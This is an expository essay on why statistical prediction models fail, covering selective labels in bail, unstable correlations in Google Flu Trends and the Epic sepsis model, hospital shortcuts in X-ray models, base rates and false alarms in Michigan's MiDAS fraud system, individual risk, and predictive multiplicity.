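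If judges release 600 of 1,000 defendants with identical recorded features, and 60 of those released miss their court date, a model trained on these cases will give all 1,000 a risk of 10 per cent. But the judges may also have considered things missing from the data, such as a defendant's demeanour, the example used in *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018). If 30 per cent of the 400 detained defendants would have missed court, the risk for the whole group is 18 per cent. No held-out test can reveal this error, because outcomes are known only for defendants whom judges released. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points out that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decisions it is supposed to improve.

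One remedy is to give more weight to released defendants who resemble the detained ones. This works only if the data include everything relevant that the judges took into account, and if every kind of defendant has some chance of release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that the law can prevent the second condition from being met. In New Hampshire, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release, which leaves no similar cases to reweight. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) substitutes experts' decisions for the outcome in cases where experts would agree. The method did well in most of the paper's simulations, including some modelled on a child-maltreatment hotline, but it depends on the experts being right when they agree.

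An analyst can calculate bounds without such a guess. If none of the 400 detained defendants would have missed court, the overall risk is 6 per cent, and if all of them would have, it is 46 per cent. To narrow that range, the analyst has to make assumptions about the missing outcomes. Assuming that detained defendants are at least as risky as released ones raises the lower bound to 10 per cent, and assuming that they are at most three times as risky lowers the upper bound to 18 per cent. The data support neither assumption, so the analyst has to justify both on other grounds. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) adds that anyone comparing an algorithm with the best achievable one must make the same assumption about the missing outcomes for both.

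Comparing lenient and strict judges, as a well-known study of bail in New York did, recovers some of the missing outcomes. Suppose a court randomly assigns 1,000 cases to each of two judges. The strict judge releases 600 defendants, of whom 60 miss court, and the lenient one releases 900, of whom 108 do. The extra 300 releases seem to have led to 48 more missed appearances, a rate of 16 per cent. The comparison still provides no information about the 100 people whom even the lenient judge detained.

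The subtraction is valid only if the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would. If the strict judge released 50 people whom the lenient one would have detained, and 20 of them missed court, the true rate among defendants only the lenient judge would release is 68 in 350, or 19 per cent. Researchers sometimes rely on a weaker condition, average monotonicity, which requires that the judges who would release a given defendant have a higher average release rate than those who would not. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* analyses how even this condition can fail when judges observe or interpret evidence differently.

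The most direct remedy is for the court to release a random selection of the people it would normally detain. Releasing 100 of the 400 would allow the court to estimate the group's risk of missing court to within about 9 percentage points. This method needs the fewest assumptions, mainly that the selection is random and that the court learns what everyone released goes on to do. The court must also be willing to release people its judges consider dangerous, and it cannot include anyone the law bars from release.

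### Whether a better target repairs the model

Defenders of these models can reply that every measure is imperfect, and that a bad target should be replaced with a better one. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded this from their own results, writing that "label biases are fixable". But Wang and colleagues include the mismatch between a target and the construct it stands for among the flaws that a design or engineering change cannot easily fix.

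The reply is partly right as it stands, because a proxy that misses cases equally often for everyone doesn't change the ranking. If police in both North and South arrested half of all offenders, every score would be half the true risk, but the model would still rank people correctly. The scores would still mislead a court that read them as probabilities of crime. The harm in the earlier example came from a difference in how often police missed offenders in North and South.

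The repair succeeded in the health case because the hospital already had diagnoses and laboratory results for the same patients, which were a better record of health than cost. Researchers could use them to measure the bias, and the manufacturer could change only the target and keep its features and training method. If a better record would be too expensive to collect for everyone, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting it for a small group, which may be too small to train a model but large enough to choose between models. For example, a hospital could thoroughly examine a few hundred people and check which of its scores best identifies those who are ill.

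Crime has no comparable record. Victim surveys can count offences that the police never hear about, but they cannot provide a list of who committed them. Some researchers have asked people about their own offending. Fogliato and colleagues mention a long-running study of adolescents in Philadelphia and in Maricopa County, Arizona, but doubt that its findings apply to older offenders or other places.

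Polygraph tests are an even harder case. One group trained a model on 2,094 recordings labelled by human examiners. After critics objected to the labels, the group replied that it had found and corrected 30 problematic ones. The critics answered, in *The unassailable nature of ground truth in scientific research*, that the corrected labels were still human opinions and that the truth in each case remained unknown. Even if a model trained this way always agreed with the examiners, that agreement would not show how often it detects a lie.

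Wang and colleagues are therefore right about criminal risk scores, at least for now, and Obermeyer and colleagues are right about the hospital programme. Where no better record than arrests exists, a developer can still accurately describe the score as the chance of a new arrest. A judge who knows this has a reason to ask how heavily the police patrol the defendant's district.

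## Correlations that fail when conditions change

An unstable correlation is an association that is real where the data were collected but fails in another place, at another time or after an intervention. A hospital may record the right outcome for the right people, find a pattern that is not due to chance, confirm it on held-out patients from the same year, and still see it fail the following year. Checking more patients from the same year usually exposes a chance correlation, but not an unstable one, because those patients come from the same conditions as the others.

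Suppose that each year 3 per cent of a hospital's patients over 65 have a heart attack, compared with 0.5 per cent of younger patients, and that how people pay has no effect on their risk. If 70 per cent of patients who pay by cheque are over 65, but only 20 per cent of other patients are, the risk is 2.25 per cent for cheque-payers and 1 per cent for the rest. The next year the hospital offers a discount for cheques, and so many younger patients switch that only 20 per cent of cheque-payers are over 65. The risk for cheque-payers falls to 1 per cent, the same as for other patients the year before. A million more records from the first year would have made the estimate of 2.25 per cent more precise, but would not have shown that the rate was about to change.

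Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained and those in which it is used. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* distinguishes two forms. In data drift, the mix of features changes. If the hospital takes over a clinic in a retirement town, its patients will be older, but a model that uses age may still be right about each of them. In concept drift, the relation between the features and the target changes, as it did for cheques. A model that relies on the old relation will then be wrong, however well it did in earlier tests.

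### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends suffered from both overfitting and unstable correlations. Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on visits to doctors for flu-like illness, and built a model from 45 of the best matches. The CDC took a week or more to collect its figures, while Google could produce an estimate within a day.

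*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) traced the model's errors to this search for matches. Some of the terms that fitted best were about high-school basketball, whose season, like flu's, is in winter. The engineers removed these terms by hand. Lazer and colleagues thought the terms should have warned the engineers that the model was overfitting a small number of cases.

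The 1,152 flu figures were a small sample for testing 50 million search terms because they were not independent. Flu rises and falls roughly once a winter, so each week's figure is close to the previous week's. If the figures had been independent, the best of 50 million unrelated terms would have correlated with them at only about 0.17. If they carried only as much information as 30 independent figures, the best unrelated term would reach about 0.8. Basketball searches matched flu because the two seasons coincide, not by chance, and that correlation holds as long as flu keeps to the winter.

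Google Flu Trends completely missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which broke out outside the usual flu season. Lazer and colleagues called this first version of the model "part flu detector, part winter detector". Google updated the model that year, but its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. They exceeded the official level by more than 50 per cent in the 2011–12 season, and in February 2013 *Nature* reported that they were more than double it.

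Overfitting explains the 2009 failure well, but the later errors probably came more from changes to Google's search engine. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun to suggest additional searches, and in February 2012 that it was offering possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as "fever" and "cough". These changes might prompt a person who searched for flu to search for flu treatments too. If each ill person makes twice as many of the relevant searches, a model with fixed weights will estimate about twice as much flu. Lazer and colleagues found that searches for treatments, and for ways to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked the model's errors.

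The news was full of alarming stories about flu in December 2012, which may also have led healthy people to search for it out of worry. This could have added to the error that winter, but it cannot explain two years of overestimates. Lazer and colleagues added that the 2009 version had coped with earlier scares, including one over bird flu in 2005–06. That is weak evidence, because the bird flu scare ended years before that version existed.

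Nobody outside Google could work out how much each cause contributed. The company never published the 45 terms, so the critics used a public tool that gave only national data, whereas Google had built the model from regional data. It is therefore plausible that the search engine was partly to blame, but the evidence is circumstantial.

A simple projection from earlier CDC figures was more accurate than Google Flu Trends, with an average error of 0.311 percentage points compared with 0.486. Even CDC figures that were three weeks old gave a better estimate of current flu. But the searches did contain useful information, because a model that combined the two sources and corrected for Flu Trends' recent errors had an average error of 0.232, a quarter less than the projection from CDC data alone. Lazer and colleagues expected search data to be most valuable for very local estimates, which the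 CDC could not practically produce.

Google revised the model again in October 2013. The same group assessed the model's next season in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of American hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems, which sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic developed the original version on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

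Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports an AUC of only 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these, or 67 per cent. It nevertheless raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18 per cent. About 12 per cent of the alerts were correct, so staff would have had to check eight patients to find one with sepsis.

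Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold and skipped the tuning that hospitals should do first. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it would also have missed more than 67 per cent of cases. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the low AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients across all thresholds. Epic's stronger point was that the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly. That is a real benefit, though it amounts to one such patient for every 38 stays with an alert.

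Distribution shift did not account for all of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figures. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, blamed the outcome the model was trained to predict. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened. The model was therefore trained to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, and could use their antibiotic orders to do so. Singh did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis, but he thought its definition of sepsis had little clinical value.

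Better evidence of instability comes from comparing hospitals under one definition. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, did this at four health systems, where the original model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Their main subject was the version that Epic released in 2022, which each hospital can retrain on its own records. It did better than the original at all four:

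| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at the other three sites, so a hospital cannot safely copy another's threshold. The model also did worse at the two specialist centres, where patients tend to have more complex illnesses and more often develop sepsis after admission. Because every site had retrained the model first, the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from retraining and how much from the new design. More than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

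Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version on 198,494 encounters in Massachusetts without showing doctors the scores. Its AUC was 0.89 under the definition it was trained on, and they detected no decline over five and a half months, which is encouraging because the training data were about a year old. But the AUC fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, often a sign that the doctor already suspects sepsis.

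*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case in the spring of 2020. The share of patients for whom the original model raised an alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 per cent. The total number of alerts rose by 43 per cent, at a time when staff had little attention to spare. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off after nurses complained. The increase does not prove that the model had become less accurate, which the study did not measure. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the patients who remained were sicker on average.

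### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

Shortcut learning occurs when a model uses a feature that correlates with the right answer in its training data but has no lasting connection with it. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) describe an example in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Radiologists had found pneumonia in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2 per cent of those from the NIH.

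The network had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from Mount Sinai and the NIH, but 0.815 on images from a third source, in Indiana. A network trained to identify which hospital an image came from was right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Knowing the hospital helps a great deal in predicting pneumonia in these data, because Mount Sinai supplied about 91 per cent of the images with pneumonia but only 20 per cent of those without. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking for any sign of disease, gave an AUC of 0.861.

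When tested on images from a single hospital, where knowing the hospital is no help, the network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. So it was probably no worse at recognising pneumonia in Indiana than in New York. The 0.931 had overstated its ability from the start, and a random held-out test could not reveal this because the shortcut worked equally well on the held-out images.

To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues assembled training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and varied only how common pneumonia was. When it was equally common in both, the network did about as well in Indiana as on held-out images from the two training hospitals. When it was nine times as common in one hospital as in the other, the network's score on the held-out images rose, but its score in Indiana did not improve.

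Removing such clues is hard because nobody has a complete list of them. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that models trained to tell COVID-19 from other pneumonia still used the source of the X-rays, even after the images were cropped to the lungs and several known differences between sources were removed. *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology*, a 2026 review, warns that the impressive results of newer and larger models on carefully selected data do not show that the models will work at another hospital with different scanners and patients.

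### Does reliable prediction need an explanation?

Harford drew a general lesson from Flu Trends, that people who do not know what lies behind a correlation cannot know what might break it. The argument has three steps:

1. A correlation lasts only as long as certain conditions do.
2. A person who knows only the correlation does not know which conditions those are.
3. That person therefore cannot tell in advance which changes will end it.

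The cheque example supports this. A hospital that knows cheques are a stand-in for age can see that a discount for paying by cheque will cause trouble and that new billing software probably won't. But the argument is about foreseeing when a correlation will fail, and a prediction can be reliable for years without that foresight. Harford accepted that correlations may be enough in a stable environment. Explanation is also a matter of degree. Google's engineers knew why people with flu search for remedies, but they lacked an account of everything else that affects how often people search for them.

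Some philosophers deny that explanation adds anything to good statistics. Cabrera's *The Fate of Explanatory Reasoning in the Age of Big Data* discusses an argument by William Roche and Elliott Sober about smoking and lung cancer. If a good sample shows that 70 per cent of people with lung cancer were heavy smokers, the probability that a person with lung cancer smoked heavily is 70 per cent. Learning that smoking would explain the cancer gives no reason to change that figure, because the sample would still give the same estimate.

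Cabrera accepts this for such cases but replies that we are entitled to rely on the 70 per cent only if smoking and cancer might be connected in some way. This reply follows Cicero, who argued that Romans should not predict the outcome of battles from the entrails of animals, even if the method had a good record, because no plausible cause or law of nature links the two. In a modern example, the price of bread in Britain and the sea level in Venice have both risen for centuries, but nobody should use one to forecast the other.

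Cabrera rejects the strong version of this requirement, which requires evidence for a particular causal explanation, because it would rule out much ordinary reasoning. For example, doctors could reasonably predict cancer in smokers before they understood the mechanism. Cabrera defends a weak version, which requires only that some causal or lawlike connection be plausible given what we already know.

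The weak version is reasonable, but a strong enough record of predictions can satisfy it without a theory. Suppose we think the chance of any link between entrails and battles is one in a million, and a diviner then correctly predicts the outcomes of 30 evenly matched battles in a row. Someone guessing would do this about once in a billion attempts. If the diviner wasn't chosen from many others because of this record, the odds are now about 1,000 to 1 that there is some link. The correlation between bread prices and sea levels does not pass this test, because two steadily rising lines provide few independent comparisons.

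The weak version also does little to protect against unstable correlations. Flu and basketball have an obvious common cause in the time of year, and cheques and heart attacks have one in age. Both correlations would meet the requirement, yet both broke down. The requirement mainly excludes chance correlations, for which statistical remedies already exist. Roche and Sober's argument has a similar gap, since it shows how to infer from a sample to the population it came from, but not whether the 70 per cent will hold in another country or decade.

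The philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch offers a more ambitious defence of big data, which Canali and Ratti, in *Between quantity and quality*, consider the most systematic available. He argues that large data sets can help to find causes, because the most successful methods do more than count how often two things occur together. They use what he calls variational induction, which tracks how an outcome changes as circumstances vary. For example, we learn that a switch controls a light by comparing a case where the switch is on with one where it is off and nothing else relevant has changed. Pietsch thinks that decision trees and neural networks work in much the same way, and that they benefit from data covering as many different circumstances as possible.

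In the hospital's case, an analyst with enough records could compare patients of the same age who pay in different ways and find that their risks are equal, which would show that payment method doesn't matter once age is known. This requires age to be in the data and to vary among people who pay in the same way. The X-ray study met neither requirement very well. Pneumonia and the hospital varied together, so the model would have been just as likely to use the shortcut after training on another million images from the same two sources. Images from 50 hospitals with different rates of pneumonia might have made it less likely to do so.

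Canali and Ratti object that more data reduce random error but not systematic error, and that the resources needed to check, label and clean data are harder to find as a data set grows. Both points are correct, but they are stronger objections to volume than to variety, which is what Pietsch mainly asks for. The resource problem does apply to variety too. Fifty hospitals will use different scanners, codes and definitions of pneumonia, and someone has to reconcile these differences before the hospitals can be meaningfully compared. Otherwise, a model may learn the differences in record-keeping.

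A more practical answer to Harford is to monitor the model and retrain it when it starts to fail. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tried this with a model that predicts deaths in hospital, using the records of 143,049 patients in Toronto. Their program compared recent patients with earlier ones and could flag a shift without data on who had died or why anything had changed. It detected a change in how often one hospital ordered certain blood tests, but found no shift when two others upgraded a different test. In a simulation covering the first months of the pandemic, a model retrained after such warnings did better than one that was not retrained.

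This approach works well when conditions change slowly. In a worked example from *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 was still usable in 2017 to 2019, with one more missed case and seven more false alarms per 100 patients. Sudden changes are harder to handle. *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift* points out that nobody could foresee how far COVID-19 would alter hospital data, so developers could adjust their models only afterwards. Understanding the earlier patients would not have predicted the virus either, so explanation has the same limit as monitoring. Retraining also has risks. Subasri and colleagues found that training for too long made the model overfit and lose what it had learned before.

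A program that looks only at features will also miss a change if only the relation between features and outcome has changed. If the hospital does not record age, and young cheque-payers replace old ones in equal numbers, its records will look the same as before while the risk falls by more than half. Detecting such a change requires data on outcomes, and how soon they arrive depends on what is being predicted. The CDC's figures could have corrected Flu Trends within two or three weeks, and a hospital learns within days whether a patient had sepsis.

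A court may take years to notice that a risk score has become inaccurate. Suppose that defendants with a certain score used to have a 20 per cent chance of a new arrest within two years, and that a change in policing raises it to 30 per cent. The court needs the outcomes of about 140 of these defendants to have a good chance of noticing. If it releases 50 a month, it will have released that many in three months, but it must wait another two years for their full results. Unless early arrests raise suspicion sooner, the court will by then have released about 1,350 people under a score that understated their chance of arrest. An official who knew how much the score depended on policing could have asked for a review as soon as policing changed.

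## How much a score says about one person

Even if policing never changes and a risk score stays accurate for defendants as a group, it may provide little information about any one of them. This is partly because, when an outcome is rare, even a good test can be wrong about most of the people it flags.

### Rare outcomes and false alarms

A false positive is a person a test flags who does not have the outcome. A false negative is a person with the outcome whom the test does not flag. Recall is the share of people with the outcome whom the test flags, and precision is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. At the University of Michigan, the original Epic sepsis model had a recall of 33 per cent and a precision of 12 per cent.

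Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of the population that has the outcome. Suppose a test catches 90 per cent of cases and clears 95 per cent of non-cases, and the base rate is 1 per cent. Among 10,000 people, the expected results are:

| | Has the outcome | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Cleared | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

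The test is right about only 90 of the 585 people it flags, or 15 per cent. Most of the flags are wrong because the test flags 5 per cent of non-cases, and there are 99 times as many non-cases as cases. Overall, the test is right about 95 per cent of people, while a rule that cleared everyone would be right about 99 per cent.

The test is still informative. It raises a flagged person's probability from 1 to 15 per cent and lowers a cleared person's to about 0.1 per cent. A flag multiplies the odds by 90/5, or 18, whatever the base rate. The test's precision is therefore 2 per cent if one person in 1,000 has the outcome, 67 per cent if one in ten does, and 95 per cent if half do. A developer who tests it on equal numbers of cases and non-cases will measure a precision of 95 per cent, but its precision will be much lower in a population where cases are rare.

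A second test can help a great deal. If it is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, a person both tests flag has a 77 per cent chance of being a case. A second test that relies on the same records tends to repeat the first one's mistakes.

The same arithmetic applies to Target's pregnancy predictions. Outlook India's *Why is my data important?* describes how the Target statistician Andrew Pole used purchases of about 25 products, including unscented lotion and mineral supplements, to give each shopper a "pregnancy prediction" score. Suppose 2 per cent of 10,000 shoppers are pregnant, and the score correctly flags 80 per cent of them but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. Target would send baby coupons to 160 pregnant shoppers and 980 others, so 86 per cent of the coupons would go to shoppers who are not pregnant. If each mailing costs $1 and each pregnant recipient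 brings in an extra $20, Target would still gain $2,060, whereas it would lose $6,000 by sending coupons to all 10,000.

Harford also distinguished between profitable predictions and infallible ones. Charles Duhigg, the journalist who made the story famous, had written that Target mixed baby coupons with offers for things like wine glasses so that pregnant customers would not feel spied on. Fung suggested that Target mixed them because it knew many of the recipients were not pregnant. Harford added that Target might have sent baby coupons to everyone on the mailing list, in which case the teenager's coupons would not be evidence of prediction. Machine Learning Times' *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?* treats the story as an example of how unsubstantiated assumptions create myths about prediction.

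### Fraud findings in Michigan

A misdirected coupon does little harm, but Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency demanded money from people based on automatic flags. From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency could use its computer system, MiDAS, to accuse a claimant of fraud, decide the case and start collecting the penalty without involving any staff.

The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the procedure in its *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*. When a claimant's statements did not match an employer's wage records, MiDAS issued a questionnaire. If the claimant did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days on paper, MiDAS recorded intentional fraud. It did the same if the claimant chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if they also indicated that any false information was unintentional. The agency then demanded the overpaid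 benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and could take the money from tax refunds and wages. It demanded $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty from Patti Jo Cahoo, who had not answered a questionnaire posted to her online account.

MiDAS used rule-based matching, not machine learning. The agency wrote its "logic trees", and the court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The agency also bought data-analysis software from SAS. But according to an earlier order, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), that software went live only in June 2015, looked for patterns the agency had defined as suspicious, and produced alerts for investigators.

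The error rate most often quoted for MiDAS, 93 per cent, comes from the state's own review, not from an audit. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state had overturned 20,965 of the first 22,427 automatic findings it re-examined. Michigan's auditor general had published a different figure, that appeals upheld only 8 per cent of computer-determined fraud findings. The final results are in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), which covers findings that claimants had not appealed:

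| How the agency had decided the case | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The state reversed about 44,000 findings. The fraud allegations of the period, including those it upheld, involved 49,910 people. Some people had several cases, so these figures do not show exactly how many were wrongly accused, but the Associated Press put the number at 20,000 or more before the review was complete. The agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. A separate $20 million settlement received final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that about 3,000 people share it.

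By the state's final count, the automatic findings had a precision of 15 per cent, the same as the test in the example above, but probably for a different reason. A discrepancy in the records is fraud only if the claimant meant to deceive, and MiDAS could not determine that. In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud.

The agency created some of the discrepancies itself. Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a week for six weeks, loses her job, and claims benefits for the remaining seven weeks of the quarter. If the agency spreads her $6,000 evenly over 13 weeks, she appears to have earned $462 in every week she claimed. For cases with some staff involvement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72 per cent of the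 reversals up to then to quarterly wage information of this kind.

The lower reversal rate in the table's second row suggests that investigators helped, but the evidence is weak because the two sets of cases may have differed and staff could apply the same logic trees. A consulting firm had advised the agency to have an examiner review the system's recommendations. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, the agency's director switched off the automatic decisions after staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often. MiDAS shows the harm an organisation can do by treating a flag as a finding of fraud. An organisation could do the same harm with a trained model's flags, but MiDAS used logic trees, so it isn't evidence that machine learning is inaccurate.

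### What a 20 per cent risk means

MiDAS gave only yes-or-no answers. Many newer systems give a probability, which at least makes the uncertainty visible. Such a score should be calibrated, meaning that about 20 per cent of the cases scored at 20 per cent have the predicted outcome.

Calibration alone is a weak requirement. If 2 in 100 of a hospital's patients have a heart attack each year, a model that gives every patient a risk of 2 per cent is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing whom to scan. A better model might give a tenth of the patients a risk of 11 per cent and the rest 1 per cent. If those figures are right, it is also perfectly calibrated, and the average is still 2 per cent. A perfect forecaster would give every patient either 0 or 100 per cent, and would be calibrated too. Calibration should therefore be judged together with how widely the scores vary, because a calibrated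 model is more useful when it separates patients into groups with very different risks.

A score of 20 per cent is most simply read as a frequency, meaning that about a fifth of the people with that score will have a heart attack. It is less clear what the score means for one patient, who will either have a heart attack or not. The records cannot show whether everyone in the group has a 20 per cent chance, or whether a fifth are certain to have a heart attack and the rest are certain not to, because about 200 of 1,000 people will have one in either case. Only another feature that separates the two kinds of people could reveal the difference.

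Each person also belongs to many groups. Person E in the hospital's table, for example, is 63 and made six clinic visits. Suppose 3 per cent of patients in their sixties have a heart attack, as do 5 per cent of patients with at least six visits and 12 per cent of those with a family history of heart disease. E belongs to all three groups, and each gives a different risk. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

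An old answer is to use the narrowest group with reliable statistics. But narrower groups contain fewer people to learn from. If only nine past patients match E closely, and one of them had a heart attack, the observed rate is 11 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.3 to 48 per cent. The narrowest group contains only E, whose outcome is still unknown. A model avoids this problem by relying on the assumption that features combine in some regular way. Patients who resemble E in only one respect can then help to estimate E's risk, though a different assumption may give a different estimate.

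In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the difficulty affects people who define probability as a physical tendency or a reasonable degree of belief, as well as those who define it as frequency. He concluded that conditional probabilities are the basic ones. On this view, E has one risk given age and another given age and family history, but no risk independent of any such condition.

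The statistician Philip Dawid reviewed the main interpretations of individual risk in *On Individual Risk* (2017) and found the concept "subtle and elusive". One approach he discusses starts from forecasts for individuals and tests them together. The forecasts must be calibrated overall and in every subgroup that an analyst could pick out from the information available beforehand. In the long run, any two sets of forecasts that use the same information and pass all these tests must agree. This makes individual risk partly objective, but only relative to the information used. Two doctors can give different figures for E and both be right if only one of them knows E's family history.

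The most defensible reading of a 20 per cent score is that a fifth of people with the same recorded features have had the outcome, and that the user knows nothing else relevant about this person. Often the user does know more. For example, a judge may know that a defendant has just had a serious stroke, which the score does not take into account.

### Can an individual risk have a margin of error?

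Forensic psychologists have argued over whether a court can learn anything about one offender from tools based on group data. In *Precision of actuarial risk assessment instruments* (2007), Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke calculated margins of error for two tools that predict violence. The margins for groups were wide. For individuals, they used the same formula with a sample size of one, and the margins were so wide that they called the individual estimates "virtually meaningless".

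For a group of 100 people of whom 20 reoffended, their formula gives a 95 per cent interval of 13 to 29 per cent. With the sample size set to one, it gives 1 to 87 per cent. The second interval would be the same if the 20 per cent came from a million people, because the formula no longer includes the size of the group. It also makes little sense, since the observed rate in a sample of one can only be 0 or 100 per cent.

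The psychiatrist Douglas Mossman and the statistician Thomas Sellke were among the first to object. Peter Imrey and Dawid later examined the argument in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) and found it seriously mistaken. The argument would seem to apply to statistical risk prediction in general, as they noted, so if it were sound, life insurers could not price policies.

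The critics are right that the formula confuses uncertainty about the risk with uncertainty about the outcome. The interval of 13 to 29 per cent describes uncertainty about the risk, and it narrows as more people are studied. But even if the risk were known to be exactly 20 per cent, nobody could tell whether this offender would be among the fifth who reoffend. Studying more people with the same recorded features will not reduce that uncertainty, though recording better features may.

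Hart, Michie and Cooke still had a reasonable practical concern. A court that detains everyone with a 20 per cent risk of violence will detain four people who would not have been violent for each one who would. This would be true even if the estimate were very precise. Whether a 20 per cent risk justifies detention depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Their concern about group estimates also holds for tools built on a few hundred people.

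### Models that disagree about the same person

An interval around a risk estimate usually leaves out uncertainty about which model to use. Suppose a court tests two models on 1,000 released defendants. Model A relies mainly on earlier arrests and model B mainly on age.

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 600 | 100 |
| Model A wrong | 100 | 200 |

Each model is right about 700 people, but they give opposite predictions for 200. Whether the court labels one of those 200 people high-risk depends on which model it uses, and overall accuracy gives no reason to choose one over the other. This is an example of predictive multiplicity, in which several models with about the same overall accuracy give different predictions for the same person.

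When two models disagree about a yes-or-no outcome, exactly one of them is wrong. The share of people they disagree about therefore cannot exceed the sum of their error rates, which is 60 per cent for these two models but 4 per cent for two that are each 98 per cent accurate. Multiplicity can be severe only where prediction is poor, as it usually is for crime.

In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) measured how often models with similar accuracy give the same person different predictions. They used eight American data sets about new arrests and missed court dates. For each, they found the most accurate weighted sum of features and searched for alternatives whose error rate was at most one percentage point higher. Depending on the data set, between 4 and 53 per cent of people would get a different prediction from at least one alternative. In data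 on 5,380 defendants scored by COMPAS, the figure was 44 per cent, and switching to a single alternative could change 17 per cent of predictions. For predictions of violent crime, 72.9 per cent of African-American defendants had conflicting predictions, compared with 37.2 per cent of White defendants.

These figures are worst cases. Marx and colleagues searched for a model that would reverse each person's prediction, and counted the person if any such model existed. When they trained 1,100 models in a more ordinary way, the 44 per cent fell to 10 per cent and the 17 per cent to 7 per cent. A developer is unlikely to find a model that reverses a particular defendant's prediction by chance, but the defendant's lawyer might reasonably look for one.

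A recent study of a system in use found more agreement among models. Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to help assess whether inmates will return to prison on a new sentence. For *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built 78 possible replacements, all similarly accurate on the training data, and tested them on 1,881 releases from 2019. All 78 agreed in nearly 70 per cent of cases, and a randomly chosen pair agreed 91 per cent of the time. The models weighted the same features quite differently, but most of their disagreements concerned people close to the cut-off.

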